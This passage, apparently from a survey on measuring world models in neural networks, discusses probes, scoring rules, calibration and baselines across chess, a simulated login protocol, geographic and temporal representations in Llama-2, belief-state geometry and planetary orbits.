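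The illegal moves themselves provide a more concrete test. If a network read the same mistaken board as the probe and applied the rules correctly, its illegal moves would be legal on the probed board. For the networks trained on the three largest sets, only 2% to 19% of the illegal moves provoked by the probe attack were. The other 81% to 98% were illegal on the probed board too. (The paper's text describes the percentages the other way round, but the caption of its table must be right, because a nearly perfect probe could hardly make most illegal moves look legal.)

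Finally, they compared sets of moves by intersection over union (the Jaccard index). The network's set contains the moves to which it gives a probability of at least 0.01. The other two sets are the moves legal on the true board and the moves legal on the probed board. Over 15,000 unseen games, the probed board's set was closer to the true set than the network's was. The difference was clearest for next-symbol training with a joint probe, where the probed board's set matched the true set throughout and the network's did not.

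This last comparison is unfair to networks trained on good games. Suppose 30 moves are legal and a network gives at least 1% probability to only eight of them and to no illegal move. Its intersection over union is 8/30, or 0.27, although it has made no mistake. The definition of soundness had removed both the threshold and the requirement of completeness, and this measure brings them back. It is fairer to the networks trained on random games or on all legal moves, which should spread their probability widely.

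An illegal move also does not prove that a network failed to use the probed board. The network might use the right board but misapply a rule, for instance by overlooking that its king is in check. Balogh and Jelasity's classification of errors is consistent with this possibility. Moving from an empty square or moving the opponent's piece clearly indicates a wrong board, but the most common errors included moving a piece that is blocked or pinned down by a check, and faults such as jumping over other pieces. These can come from a wrong board or from a poor grasp of the rules.

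Their abstract nevertheless concludes that the extracted boards have no causal role in most of the models. Karvonen tested for such a role directly. He chose a piece that his network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations, to simulate removing it from the board. He then checked whether the network's next move was legal on a board with that piece removed. Without the edit, about 41% of moves were legal, since the network usually moved the missing piece. With the edit, 92% were legal for the 16-layer network and 90% for an 8-layer one.

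The two results can both be right. Karvonen's probes were most accurate in the middle to late layers, at layer 6 of 8 and layer 12 of 16, and he labelled pieces "mine" and "yours". Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, with labels for white and black. By that layer, a network may already have converted its representation of the board into a choice of move. Their results do show, more narrowly, that a probe can score perfectly on every square even when the network's moves hardly depend on that information at that layer.

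### Grading a board by the moves it allows

Sets of legal moves can also show how serious a mistake on the board is. In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, a general language model from 2024, the moves of a game and asked it to write out the resulting position in standard notation. They object to the usual ways of scoring the answer because exact match does not show how close a wrong answer came, and edit distance, the number of characters that must be changed, counts every character equally. An answer that omits a king may have an edit distance of 1 and over 98% of the squares right, but it is not a valid chess position.

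Their alternative compares what the players could do next. Let *T* be the set of all sequences of *m* moves that are legal from the true position, and *A* the set of those that are legal from the position in the model's answer. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|T \cap A|}{|A|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|T \cap A|}{|T|}$$

Precision falls when the written position permits illegal moves, and recall falls when it rules out legal ones. These are graded counterparts of soundness and completeness, and intersection over union combines precision and recall into one number. If the answer has all 64 squares right but gives the wrong player the next move, precision and recall are both zero, because no legal sequence that starts with a white move is also legal when black moves first. A misplaced pawn that blocks nothing and can hardly move would lower both scores very little.

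The number of sequences grows very quickly with *m*, so Harang and colleagues estimate both scores by sampling, choosing uniformly among the legal moves at each step. They applied this to 10,000 Lichess games cut off after 5 to 50 moves, with *m* = 4. Average precision fell from about 0.6 for the shortest games to 0.015 for the longest. They report about 0.0008 for random boards, so the scores for short games are far above chance.

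These numbers depend heavily on *m*. If every step had the same chance *p* of staying legal, precision would be $p^m$. A score of 0.6 at four moves would then mean that 88% of single steps were legal, and the same board would score only 0.28 at ten moves. A score of 0.015 at four moves would mean that about 35% of steps were legal. As with the length of continuations in the taxi tests, scores are comparable only at the same depth. A short depth also misses errors that affect legality only after more moves, such as a wrong record of the right to castle while pieces still block the move.

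Over the whole sample, Kendall's tau between the new score and edit distance was 0.69, which means that they put about 84% of pairs of answers in the same order, leaving ties aside. Some of that agreement must come from both scores getting worse as games get longer. When games were grouped by length, the agreement was lower in the groups with longer games. The new score therefore adds most where the boards are already bad, and there it helps to know whether anything playable is left.

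The score still measures the board that the model writes out. Harang and colleagues accept that a model may track the position but fail to write it out, and that the wording of the request can change the result. Their method also needs a program that implements the rules, which is available for chess but not for most subjects described in text.

### Average case and worst case

Someone who wants software to predict the next move in ordinary human games has little reason to care that a hostile program can make it predict an illegal one. The relevant figure is the average error rate over such games, which can be converted to the share of games with an illegal move. With an error rate of 0.15% per move and 35 moves per player, about 5% of games would contain an illegal move if errors were independent. That may be tolerable if a rule checker catches the illegal moves, but not if an illegal move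 forfeits the game.

The worst case matters when another party chooses the inputs. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes a program that was trained to beat one strong Go program and won 1,000 out of 1,000 games against it. It did so by getting its opponent to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. The strong program's results against ordinary opponents did not reveal this weakness, and anyone who knows the trick can repeat it.

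A claim that a network has learned the rules of chess also needs worst-case testing, even if nobody intends to attack the network, because the rules hold in every position. One illegal move refutes the literal claim. The network may still have learned something like the rules, and graded results are more informative about this because a network that fails only after a long search approximates the rules better than one that fails within a few moves.

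An average over deliberately unfamiliar cases falls between the two. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, trained networks on 10 million human games to output the complete position after every move. They count a position as correct only if all 75 of its parts are correct, including the 64 squares, the player to move and the castling rights. On new human games, the larger networks do so well that different designs get nearly the same score. On random legal games of the same lengths, the designs still score differently, even at the largest size tested, about 43 million parameters. Both tests use the same pass mark, so the random games separate the designs better only because of the choice of games.

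## A login protocol in which one state is not tracked

An average over many states can hide a network's confusion of just two of them, even on well-chosen test cases. An informal experiment published on an internet forum in August 2026 gives an example. The small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B read about 4,000 simulated sessions in which a software agent used a website with a login page.

An agent may read pages at any time, but may write only after logging in. A third failed login attempt locks the account permanently, and logging out resets the number of failures to zero. A session is in one of six states: logged in, logged out with zero, one or two failures, locked, or "rule broken", which is also permanent. The rules form a finite automaton without redundant states, so some later action can expose any confusion between two of them. For instance, another login attempt is legal after two failures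 but breaks a rule if the account is locked.

The current state never appears in the transcripts, and the third failure produces the same error message as the first two. Only a reader who counts the failures can know that the account is locked.

The experimenters trained a linear probe on the activations after each event and tested it on held-out sessions. The probe identified the correct state 88.6% of the time. Always guessing the most common state would be correct 20% of the time, and a classifier given only the transcript was correct 76.9% of the time. The probe's corrected score is 0.86 against the most-common-state baseline and 0.51 against the transcript classifier.

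Another test covered positions where the same events in a different order would produce a different state. A login and a logout, for example, leave the session logged in or logged out depending on which came last. No method that ignores order can get more than 60.4% of these positions right. The probe got 80.8%, about halfway from that ceiling to a perfect score.

The activations therefore carry information about order, but the model does not have to keep a running record of the state. The most recent login or logout shows whether the session is logged in, and the probe might be detecting a trace of that event. A classifier given the last few events in order would be a better baseline for testing this.

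The experimenters ran two controls. In the first, an untrained network scored much lower than the trained one. In the second, probes trained on random labels tied to the transcript's phrasing showed that high scores in the early layers came partly from memorised templates. The experimenters therefore used layer 18, even though accuracy peaked at layer 4.

### Two failures or three

A per-state error table, or confusion matrix, lists how often the probe gave each reading for each true state. The probe read "logged in" and "zero failures" correctly about 96% of the time, but "two failures" only 70% of the time, mostly because it mistook that state for "locked". No state accounts for more than 20% of the positions, so the errors on "two failures" lower the average by at most 6 points.

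On the order-dependent positions, when the probe had to choose between just these two states, it was right 50.8% of the time, and no layer did meaningfully better than chance. In a second set of sessions, with different wording and the rules stated at the start, accuracy was still only 56%.

The result supports the claim that the model doesn't correctly count failed attempts since the last reset, but not the experimenters' broader conclusion that it can't count to three. Suppose two sessions each have one login, one logout and three failed attempts. The failure count ends at two if one failure comes before the login and two come after the logout, but the account is locked if all three come after the logout. To tell these sessions apart, the model must count only the failures since the last reset. A model that counted failures over the whole session would fail this test but could still recognise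 a locked account in sessions without a logout.

The errors also changed with time. Immediately after the second failure, the probe correctly identified the "two failures" state 82% of the time. This fell to 34% after two to four uneventful turns and to 10% after five to eight, with most of the wrong readings being "locked". Accuracy on accounts that really were locked rose from 59% to as much as 96%, mainly because the probe came to output "locked" almost every time. Average accuracy for the two states fell from about 70% to about 53%.

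The experimenters say the model becomes more certain that the account is locked, but base rates could produce the same drift. A locked account stays locked, whereas a session with two failures changes state as soon as the agent tries again. Suppose the two states are equally common right after a failure, and an open account has a 30% chance of a new attempt on each later turn. After six turns, only 0.7⁶, or 12%, of the open sessions are still in the "two failures" state, so 89% of the sessions still in either state are locked. A probe that could detect the turns without an attempt but not the number of failures would learn from its training labels to output "locked". Comparing the probe's readings with the true share of locked accounts at each delay would show how much of the drift this explains.

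### Two probes trained on separate halves

A probe's output can be wrong for two reasons. In a model error, the network represents the wrong state and the probe decodes it correctly. In a probe error, the activations do not determine the state, or the probe decodes them incorrectly. Both kinds of error can produce the same accuracy and confusion matrix.

To distinguish them, the experimenters used a split-half test. They divided the training sessions into two halves and trained a new probe on each. They then counted how often the two new probes gave the same reading at positions where the original probe had been wrong. If the activations clearly encode a false state, both probes should find it, whereas if the activations encode nothing relevant, each probe's reading depends on chance patterns in its half of the data.

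The new probes agreed in 34% of cases. The original probe had made 29 of the 30 possible kinds of error, each pairing a true state with a wrong reading, and agreement on any one kind never exceeded 62%. The experimenters infer that the original probe was guessing.

It is hard to judge whether 34% is low without knowing how often the probes would agree by chance. Two probes that guess evenly among six states agree 17% of the time, but two that guess evenly between "two failures" and "locked" agree 50% of the time. Calculating the expected agreement requires knowing how often each probe gives each reading.

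Testing only the original probe's errors also lowers the agreement. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that equally good models disagree mostly on the items they often get wrong. A simple calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose each half-probe independently makes a two-way choice correctly with probability *q*. Suppose the original probe follows them when they agree and is right half the time when they don't. Among its errors, the share on which the half-probes agree is

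$$\frac{(1-q)^2}{(1-q)^2 + q(1-q)} = 1-q$$

Half-probes that are right 66% of the time would then agree on 34% of the original's errors, and better half-probes would agree on fewer. Low agreement suggests that the errors are unstable, but the activations may still contain usable information about the state.

Some instability comes from probe training. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) compared ten probes trained on different subsets of the same data and found an average cosine similarity of only 0.25 between their weights. Probes with different weights can still give the same answers, but they are likely to give different ones where the evidence is weak.

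Halving the data adds further noise. If numerical scores from the two halves have a correlation of *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the full data as 2*r*/(1 + *r*), so a correlation of 0.60 gives a reliability of 0.75. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses the formula to correct measurements of how unstable a model's answers are. It doesn't apply directly to the share of matching labels, but halving the data makes the login probes noisier too. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) classes an effect as unresolvable if its split-half correlation is below 0.3, and warns against treating a small correlation with such an effect as evidence of no association.

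High agreement between two login probes would not have proved a model error either, because both could have learned to answer "locked" after a long period of inactivity. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reported a similar problem when it applied a split-half test to circuits, the parts of a network thought to produce a behaviour. In one model, Gemma-3-12B, the two halves of the data yielded similar circuits for open-ended judgments, but those circuits did not account for the behaviour.

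A more basic problem is that the probes are trained on the true states, not the states the model represents. Suppose the model represents every session with two failures exactly as it represents a locked account. The probe is then trained on the same activations with both labels, and its choice between them depends on noise. Two half-probes would often disagree, as they did here, even though the model consistently represented these sessions as locked. The split-half test can detect a model that usually represents two failures correctly and occasionally miscounts, but it can't distinguish a model that always merges the two states from one that represents neither.

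*Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (2023) fits a distribution over many possible probes and separates two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too few examples, and more data can reduce it. Aleatory uncertainty remains when similar activations have different labels. This distinction would help to tell a badly trained probe from activations that do not separate the states, but not to tell a merged state from a missing one.

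### Whether the model keeps a count

The login model only processed the sessions, with no question about whether the account was locked. It may collect the relevant facts only when a question requires them, as the models that tracked boxes did. In those models, Tang and colleagues also could not read a box's updated contents from the activations at the words that described the change. One could test this explanation by ending each login transcript with a question about the account and probing the activations at the question's last word.

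A model closely related to the login model does seem to represent counts. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct how often a word appears in a list. The model answered 8 for a list of ten, but linear probes on its late layers explained 96.4% to 99.0% of the variation in the correct counts (R² of 0.964 to 0.990). One component, at about 86% of the network's depth, overwrote the count with the wrong answer.

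Venkatesh's test, which appears to give the opposite result to the login test, is easier to pass. It used 13 prompts, one for each count from 3 to 15. A higher count always meant a longer list, so the probe could have relied on length alone. In the login sessions, uneventful turns weaken the link between count and length.

R² also makes the readings look more precise than they are. The numbers from 3 to 15 have a variance of 14, so an R² of 0.978, the average for these layers, means an error variance of 0.31 and a typical error of 0.55. If the errors are normally distributed, rounding the probe's prediction gives the exact count only about 63% of the time. On counts from 0 to 3, the same typical error would give an R² of 0.75. A probe can therefore have an R² near 1 and still often confuse two with three.

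Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, rounded the probe's readings and scored them as correct only if they matched the exact count. In six larger models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, the early-layer readings were correct 69% to 96% of the time on lists short enough for the model to count reliably. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction at the last word left the answer unchanged at almost every layer they tried, but shifting them across all the listed items changed the answer in three of the models.

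The login experimenters planned to give the model a tempting task that required writing, and to check whether the probe could predict when the model would break a rule. They abandoned this test because they could not tell model errors from probe errors. It would still have been useful, since whether the model tried another login or stopped would give evidence on the same question without relying on the probe.

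*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) compared a probe's predictions with the model's answers. Each prompt listed eight names, each with a task, then added 64 random tokens and asked for one person's task. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 45% of these questions correctly. When it was wrong, a linear probe still found the right task 34% of the time, compared with 12.5% for picking one of the listed tasks at random. Cases where the model is wrong but the probe is right differ from both kinds of error in the split-half test.

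In a version of the task with six names, the researchers then shifted the model's activations away from its own answer and towards the probe's reading. The model's accuracy rose from 32% to 41.5%. The shift corrected 31% of the model's errors, compared with 5% for a random shift of the same size, so the direction the probe found influences the answer.

The results were much weaker when a later instruction changed somebody's task. The probe then did little better than the baseline on the model's errors, and adding the rule for such changes to the prompt did not raise the model's accuracy. In the login protocol, the model also had to discard old information, and stating the rules also helped little. The login failure could therefore plausibly come from a general difficulty with updates rather than a specific inability to count.

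### Confident and hesitant errors

The login probe gave its wrong readings with 79% to 93% confidence. Accuracy ignores this number, but scores for probabilities use it. Suppose the true state is "two failures" and two probes both choose "locked", dividing whatever probability is left equally among the other four states:

| Probe | Probability of "two failures" | Probability of "locked" | Accuracy | Log loss | Brier score |
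|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0 | 4.06 bits | 1.69 |
| Hesitant | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.15 bits | 0.55 |

Log loss is the penalty in bits from the four-square board, averaged over cases:

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 p_i(y_i)$$

where $p_i(y_i)$ is the probability that the probe gave to the true state in case *i*. Logistic probes already train on this penalty, usually with natural logarithms and an extra penalty on large weights, as *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) sets out. The Brier score, in the form for several classes that *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) gives, adds up squared errors over all the states:

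$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k}(p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

where $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the true state and 0 for the others. Lower is better for both. A probe that gave each of the six states equal probability would score 2.58 bits and 0.83, so the confident probe does worse than one that knows nothing, and the hesitant probe does better. Log loss has no upper limit, and a single true state with probability zero makes it infinite, while the Brier score cannot exceed 2. Neither gives credit for naming a neighbouring count. Confusing two failures with three costs as much as confusing two failures with "logged in" at the same probabilities.

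Both scores reward honest probabilities. If the chance of "two failures" is *q*, "locked" is the only alternative, and the probe reports *p*, its expected Brier score is

$$2\left[(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)\right]$$

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. On positions where the activations can't separate two equally common states, a probe that always reports 50% scores 0.50, with a log loss of 1 bit. One that picks a state at random and reports 86% confidence scores 0.76 and 1.53 bits. Both would be right half the time.

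### Calibration

A probe is well calibrated if, among its readings with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts readings into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $B_m$ is the set of readings in bin *m*. Confidence on the errors alone cannot show whether the login probe is badly calibrated. Even a perfectly calibrated probe is wrong in 14% of the cases where it is 86% confident, and all of those errors carry 86% confidence. The stronger sign of trouble is the 50.8% accuracy on the order-dependent choice between two states. If the probe is similarly confident whenever it makes that choice, its confidence is about 35 points too high there, and the average over all six states would partly hide this.

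A low ECE doesn't show that a probe tracks the state either. A probe that ignored the activations and always reported each state's overall frequency would be almost perfectly calibrated but would track nothing. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) therefore uses the Brier score and log loss as its main empirical measures and ECE as a secondary one.

Other probes show overconfidence more directly. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained linear probes to tell correct medical answers from wrong ones. With textbook wording, the probes scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one 77.5% of the time on average. But across four models and four styles of writing, their average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.341. Each probe had only 800 training examples and more weights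 than that, which often leads to extreme confidence.

Mishra and colleagues then refitted the confidences on separate data. Platt scaling, which passes the probe's scores through a fitted S-shaped curve, reduced the average ECE to 0.135. They note that nearly all the results stayed above 0.05, the usual limit for good calibration. But with only about 100 test examples in ten bins, chance variation alone would give even a perfectly calibrated probe an ECE of roughly 0.1. Isotonic regression, which fits a flexible curve that never decreases, gave a higher ECE of 0.234, probably because it overfitted the small sample. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the same method largely corrected the biased predictions of linear probes for concepts in stories.

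Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, instead used the Brier score from the start to train probes that estimate whether a language model has correctly judged which of two answers is better. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on tasks with objectively correct answers, the probe's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.025, compared with 0.131 for the confidence the model stated in words. On an easier, unfamiliar benchmark, the probe was underconfident, and its ECE of 0.067 was worse than the model's 0.045.

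Recalibrating the login probe might turn its confident guesses into something close to "two failures or locked, equally likely", but it could not recover a count that the activations lack. A probe's confidence also may not predict when the model will answer wrongly. In experiments by Ravulapalli and colleagues, the probe's confidence predicted wrong answers no better than the model's own confidence did, but a score that also recorded whether the probe and the model disagreed predicted them better. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found that a probe could detect errors planted in a model's context almost perfectly, yet could not predict which of them would reach the final answer.

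## Coordinates, dates and orbits

The scores for the login states gave no credit for near misses because, unlike latitudes, dates and planetary positions, those states have no built-in measure of nearness. Predictions of a quantity are almost never exactly right, so exact match is useless unless researchers choose a tolerance, such as 25 km. They usually grade errors by size instead, but there are several ways to do this, and the same map can score well on one and poorly on another.

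### R² and rank correlation

The commonest grade is R²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is a true value, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average of the true values. Perfect predictions score 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse is negative. R² is therefore a corrected score in the sense of the first section, with squared error as the measure and the average as the baseline.

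Spearman's rank correlation ignores the values and compares only their order. If $d_i$ is the difference between an item's true rank and its predicted rank among *n* items, and there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

which is 1 for the right order and −1 for the reverse. Suppose five cities lie 100 km apart along a railway, and two probes predict their positions in kilometres:

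| | True position | Squeezed map | Swapped map |
|---|---|---|---|
| City A | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| City B | 100 | 160 | 160 |
| City C | 200 | 170 | 150 |
| City D | 300 | 180 | 300 |
| City E | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| R² | | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| Rank correlation | | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Average error | | 72 km | 22 km |
| Cities within 25 km | | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The squeezed map crowds four cities into 30 km but has a perfect rank correlation. The swapped map has two cities in the wrong order but scores better on every other measure.

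R² also depends on how spread out the true values are, as it did for the counts of repeated words. A typical error of 500 km gives an R² of 0.99 if the places have a standard deviation of 5,000 km, as they might across the world. Within a country where the standard deviation is 300 km, the same error gives an R² of −1.8.

### Places and dates in Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a literal map of the world from Llama-2. They ran the names of places, people, works and news events through the model, recorded the activations at the last word fragment of each name, and trained linear ridge probes to predict coordinates or dates from them. The table gives R² on names held out from training, for probes at 60% of the network's depth in the smallest and largest models.

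| Names | Number | Predicted quantity | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | latitude and longitude | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | latitude and longitude | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | latitude and longitude | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.788 | 0.885 |
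| News headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 |

Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones, scoring 0.926 for world places in the largest model. Asking the model for the location before giving the name made almost no difference to the scores, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered them.

Gurnee and Tegmark saw that a probe could reach a high R² even if the model had no map. If the activations merely record which country a place is in, the probe can learn each country's average latitude from its training labels. To test this, they trained probes with one country left out and scored them on that country. Their measure, proximity error, is the share of all places whose predicted locations are closer to the target place's true location than the target's own prediction is. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164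 when the country was left out. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position, which they call weak evidence for a map in the model's own coordinates. For New York, leaving out a borough raised the error from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not far from random.

They also compressed the activations to their few directions of greatest variance and found that rank correlation recovered much faster than R² as they added directions. They infer that the model represents space and time explicitly, and that the probe needs the extra directions to convert the model's scale into degrees and years. Some of this gap is arithmetic, because R² for a least-squares fit is roughly the square of the ordinary correlation between predictions and truth. A correlation of 0.7, for example, corresponds to an R² of only 0.49.

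### How much of the map is in word counts

Place names from the same region tend to occur near the same words, such as the names of a language, a currency or a neighbouring city. Li and colleagues, whose paper defines a world model through simple functions, point out that tables of such co-occurrences already contain a rough linear map. Their definition of a learned world model excludes anything an equally simple function could read from the data, so they say more work is needed before anyone can call Llama-2's map learned.

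A single place name does not contain these co-occurrences, so Llama-2 must at least have learned them from its training text. Whether it learned anything more is still an open question. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this on the same places and people with static word vectors, which summarise the words that tend to appear near a given word and are the same in every context. He compared them with Llama-2-7B and with Pythia-2.8B, a smaller open language model. He also used vectors from Wikipedia that represent a particular place rather than the words in its name.

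| Source of the prediction | R², latitude / longitude | Correlation within countries | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Vectors for each Wikipedia entry | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

The Wikipedia vectors match Pythia on R², and Barenholtz stresses this tie. But Pythia's median error is less than half theirs. R² squares the errors, so putting a few places on the wrong continent can cancel out greater precision everywhere else. Pythia must put most places much closer to their true positions but make some much larger mistakes. Someone who wants a usable map of most places would prefer Pythia.

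The country baseline weakens the original result more. Guessing the average position of each place's true country scores 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the models, although it puts every French town on the same spot. Replacing each of Llama-2's predictions with its average prediction for the true country raised R² from 0.88 to 0.93 or more. For historical figures, knowing only the century gives an R² that rounds to 1.00. Llama-2's median error is 95 years, yet its R² is 0.78 on dates that span nearly 2,800 years.

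Another of Barenholtz's tests suggests that the model encodes more about where places lie within their countries than these figures show. He removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear function of the country label could predict. The R² for coordinates fell to 0.01 or less, but a new probe trained on what was left ordered places within their countries better than the original probe had. Its correlations were 0.55 and 0.53, compared with 0.35 and 0.23. The original probe minimised squared error over the whole world, where 96% of the variation lies between countries, so ordering towns within France correctly would have reduced its error very little. When he also removed the part that static word vectors could predict, the new probe's correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39.

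This remaining order is the best evidence in these data for something beyond simple word association, though richer associations might also explain it. It does not amount to a map that extends to unknown regions, because when each continent was left out in turn, predictions of its coordinates were worse than guessing the continent's average, for every kind of vector and both models.

### Beliefs as points in a triangle

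In other experiments the quantity to be read is itself a set of probabilities. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on symbols from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between states an observer cannot see and emits a symbol at each move. An ideal observer keeps a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state, and updates it after every symbol *x*:

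$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

Here η is the old belief as a row of numbers, **1** is a column of ones, and $T^{(x)}$ lists the probabilities of emitting *x* while moving from each state to each other state.

One of their examples is a sequence that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. Its hidden state is which of these three comes next. An observer who doesn't know the position at first gives each a probability of 1/3. After seeing a 1, the observer gives a probability of 2/3 to the random digit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. After a second 1, the observer knows that the fixed 0 comes next.

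Different beliefs can imply the same next prediction. After "01", the observer knows that the next digit is random. After "10", the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases it is a 0 half the time, but the digits after it follow different patterns. A network that kept only next-digit probabilities would lose this difference, just as a taxi network that kept only the legal turns would lose the difference between places where the same turns are legal.

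When a process has three hidden states, a belief about which one it is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle, with each corner representing certainty about one state. The possible beliefs for a process called Mess3 form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from 64 activations to the triangle and recovered the fractal with a mean squared error of 0.0003 to 0.0004, or a typical error of no more than about 0.02 in each probability. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fit put every point near the centre.

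A second process with 36 possible beliefs gave a better test, because many of its beliefs imply the same next symbol. Distances between beliefs in the network matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions. This worked only when the activations of all layers were combined. A network could fail this linear test and still predict well, since another researcher had hand-built a transformer that solves the process perfectly without representing its beliefs linearly.

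Such processes are especially useful because testers can compute the right answer exactly. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the approach to interacting agents and contrasts it with attempts to infer an unknown world model from behaviour.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) moves the test closer to ordinary language by hiding a variable with eight states in documents. A probe on the best layer of a model trained on these documents gave an R² of 0.49 against the ideal observer's beliefs. The probe's most likely state was the true state 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer, which also makes errors because the text often leaves the state uncertain. This pass-fail score therefore penalises a network for uncertainty it should have, while the distance to the ideal belief does not.

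In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) found similar structure in six general language models not trained on these processes. They gave each model 20,000 symbols from one of 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the beliefs in the later part of the sequence with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99.

An R² of zero is too low a baseline for these scores. When Balcells and colleagues gave the models sequences of independent symbols, which have no hidden structure to track, probes still recovered the beliefs that the full process would have implied, with a surprisingly high R² for three of the four families of processes. For Mess3, beliefs and next-symbol probabilities are linear functions of each other, so no linear probe can show which of the two a model represents.

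They therefore also changed the belief in the activations and compared the model's next-symbol probabilities *q* with the probabilities *p* that the new belief implies. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

which is the extra log loss from predicting with *q* when *p* is true. Edits in the last third of the layers brought the output about as close to the new target as the unedited model's output was to the original one. Inserting a random belief did not move the output towards the target.

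### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Planetary motion is a world of quantities in which accurate predictions are possible without the underlying law. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

between two bodies with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance *r*. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, the 2025 paper by part of the taxi team, asks whether a network trained on orbits acquires Newton's state variables or only the ability to continue a curve.

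The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had the network predict the next bin, as a language model predicts the next word. On new systems its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. A high R² is easy to get here because planets move little between observations. Repeating a planet's last position already removes 99.8% of the squared error of guessing its average position, which gives an R² of 0.998. The network's predictions were still excellent, with a squared error one step ahead about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position.

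To look for the law behind them, the researchers devised the inductive bias probe, which tests how a network generalises from a few examples. They invented 100 quantities, each a linear function of the true state (the planet's relative position and velocity and the masses), and made a set of 100 examples for each. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each set. Then they gave all the copies the same new inputs and recorded which inputs received similar predictions. They repeated the procedure with an "oracle" that was given the true state. If the network generalises from the state, two inputs that receive similar predictions from the oracle should also receive similar predictions from the network.

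Accuracy would be the wrong score for this test, because many functions of the state fit the same 100 examples but differ elsewhere. For worlds with discrete states, such as Othello, the method becomes a test of compression and distinction in the copies' predictions. For orbits, the comparison is graded. The network did poorly, often giving similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

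The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the force itself and searched for a short formula that fitted its predictions, a method called symbolic regression. They did this on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$$

which ignores the distance and the second mass and can only vary between 0.54 and 1. A simple predictor with access to the true state led to Newton's law on all five samples.

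The five formulas show that the network's force predictions follow no simple common law. They do not show that it computes five strange laws, because the search returns a formula whatever it is given. The comparison with the oracle is also uneven, because the oracle received each planet's mass and the network could not have learned it from the trajectory. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit around a much heavier star. The researchers reduced this problem by including two known forces from every test orbit in the training set. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where the mass ratio can be worked out from the motions, and again failed to recover the law.

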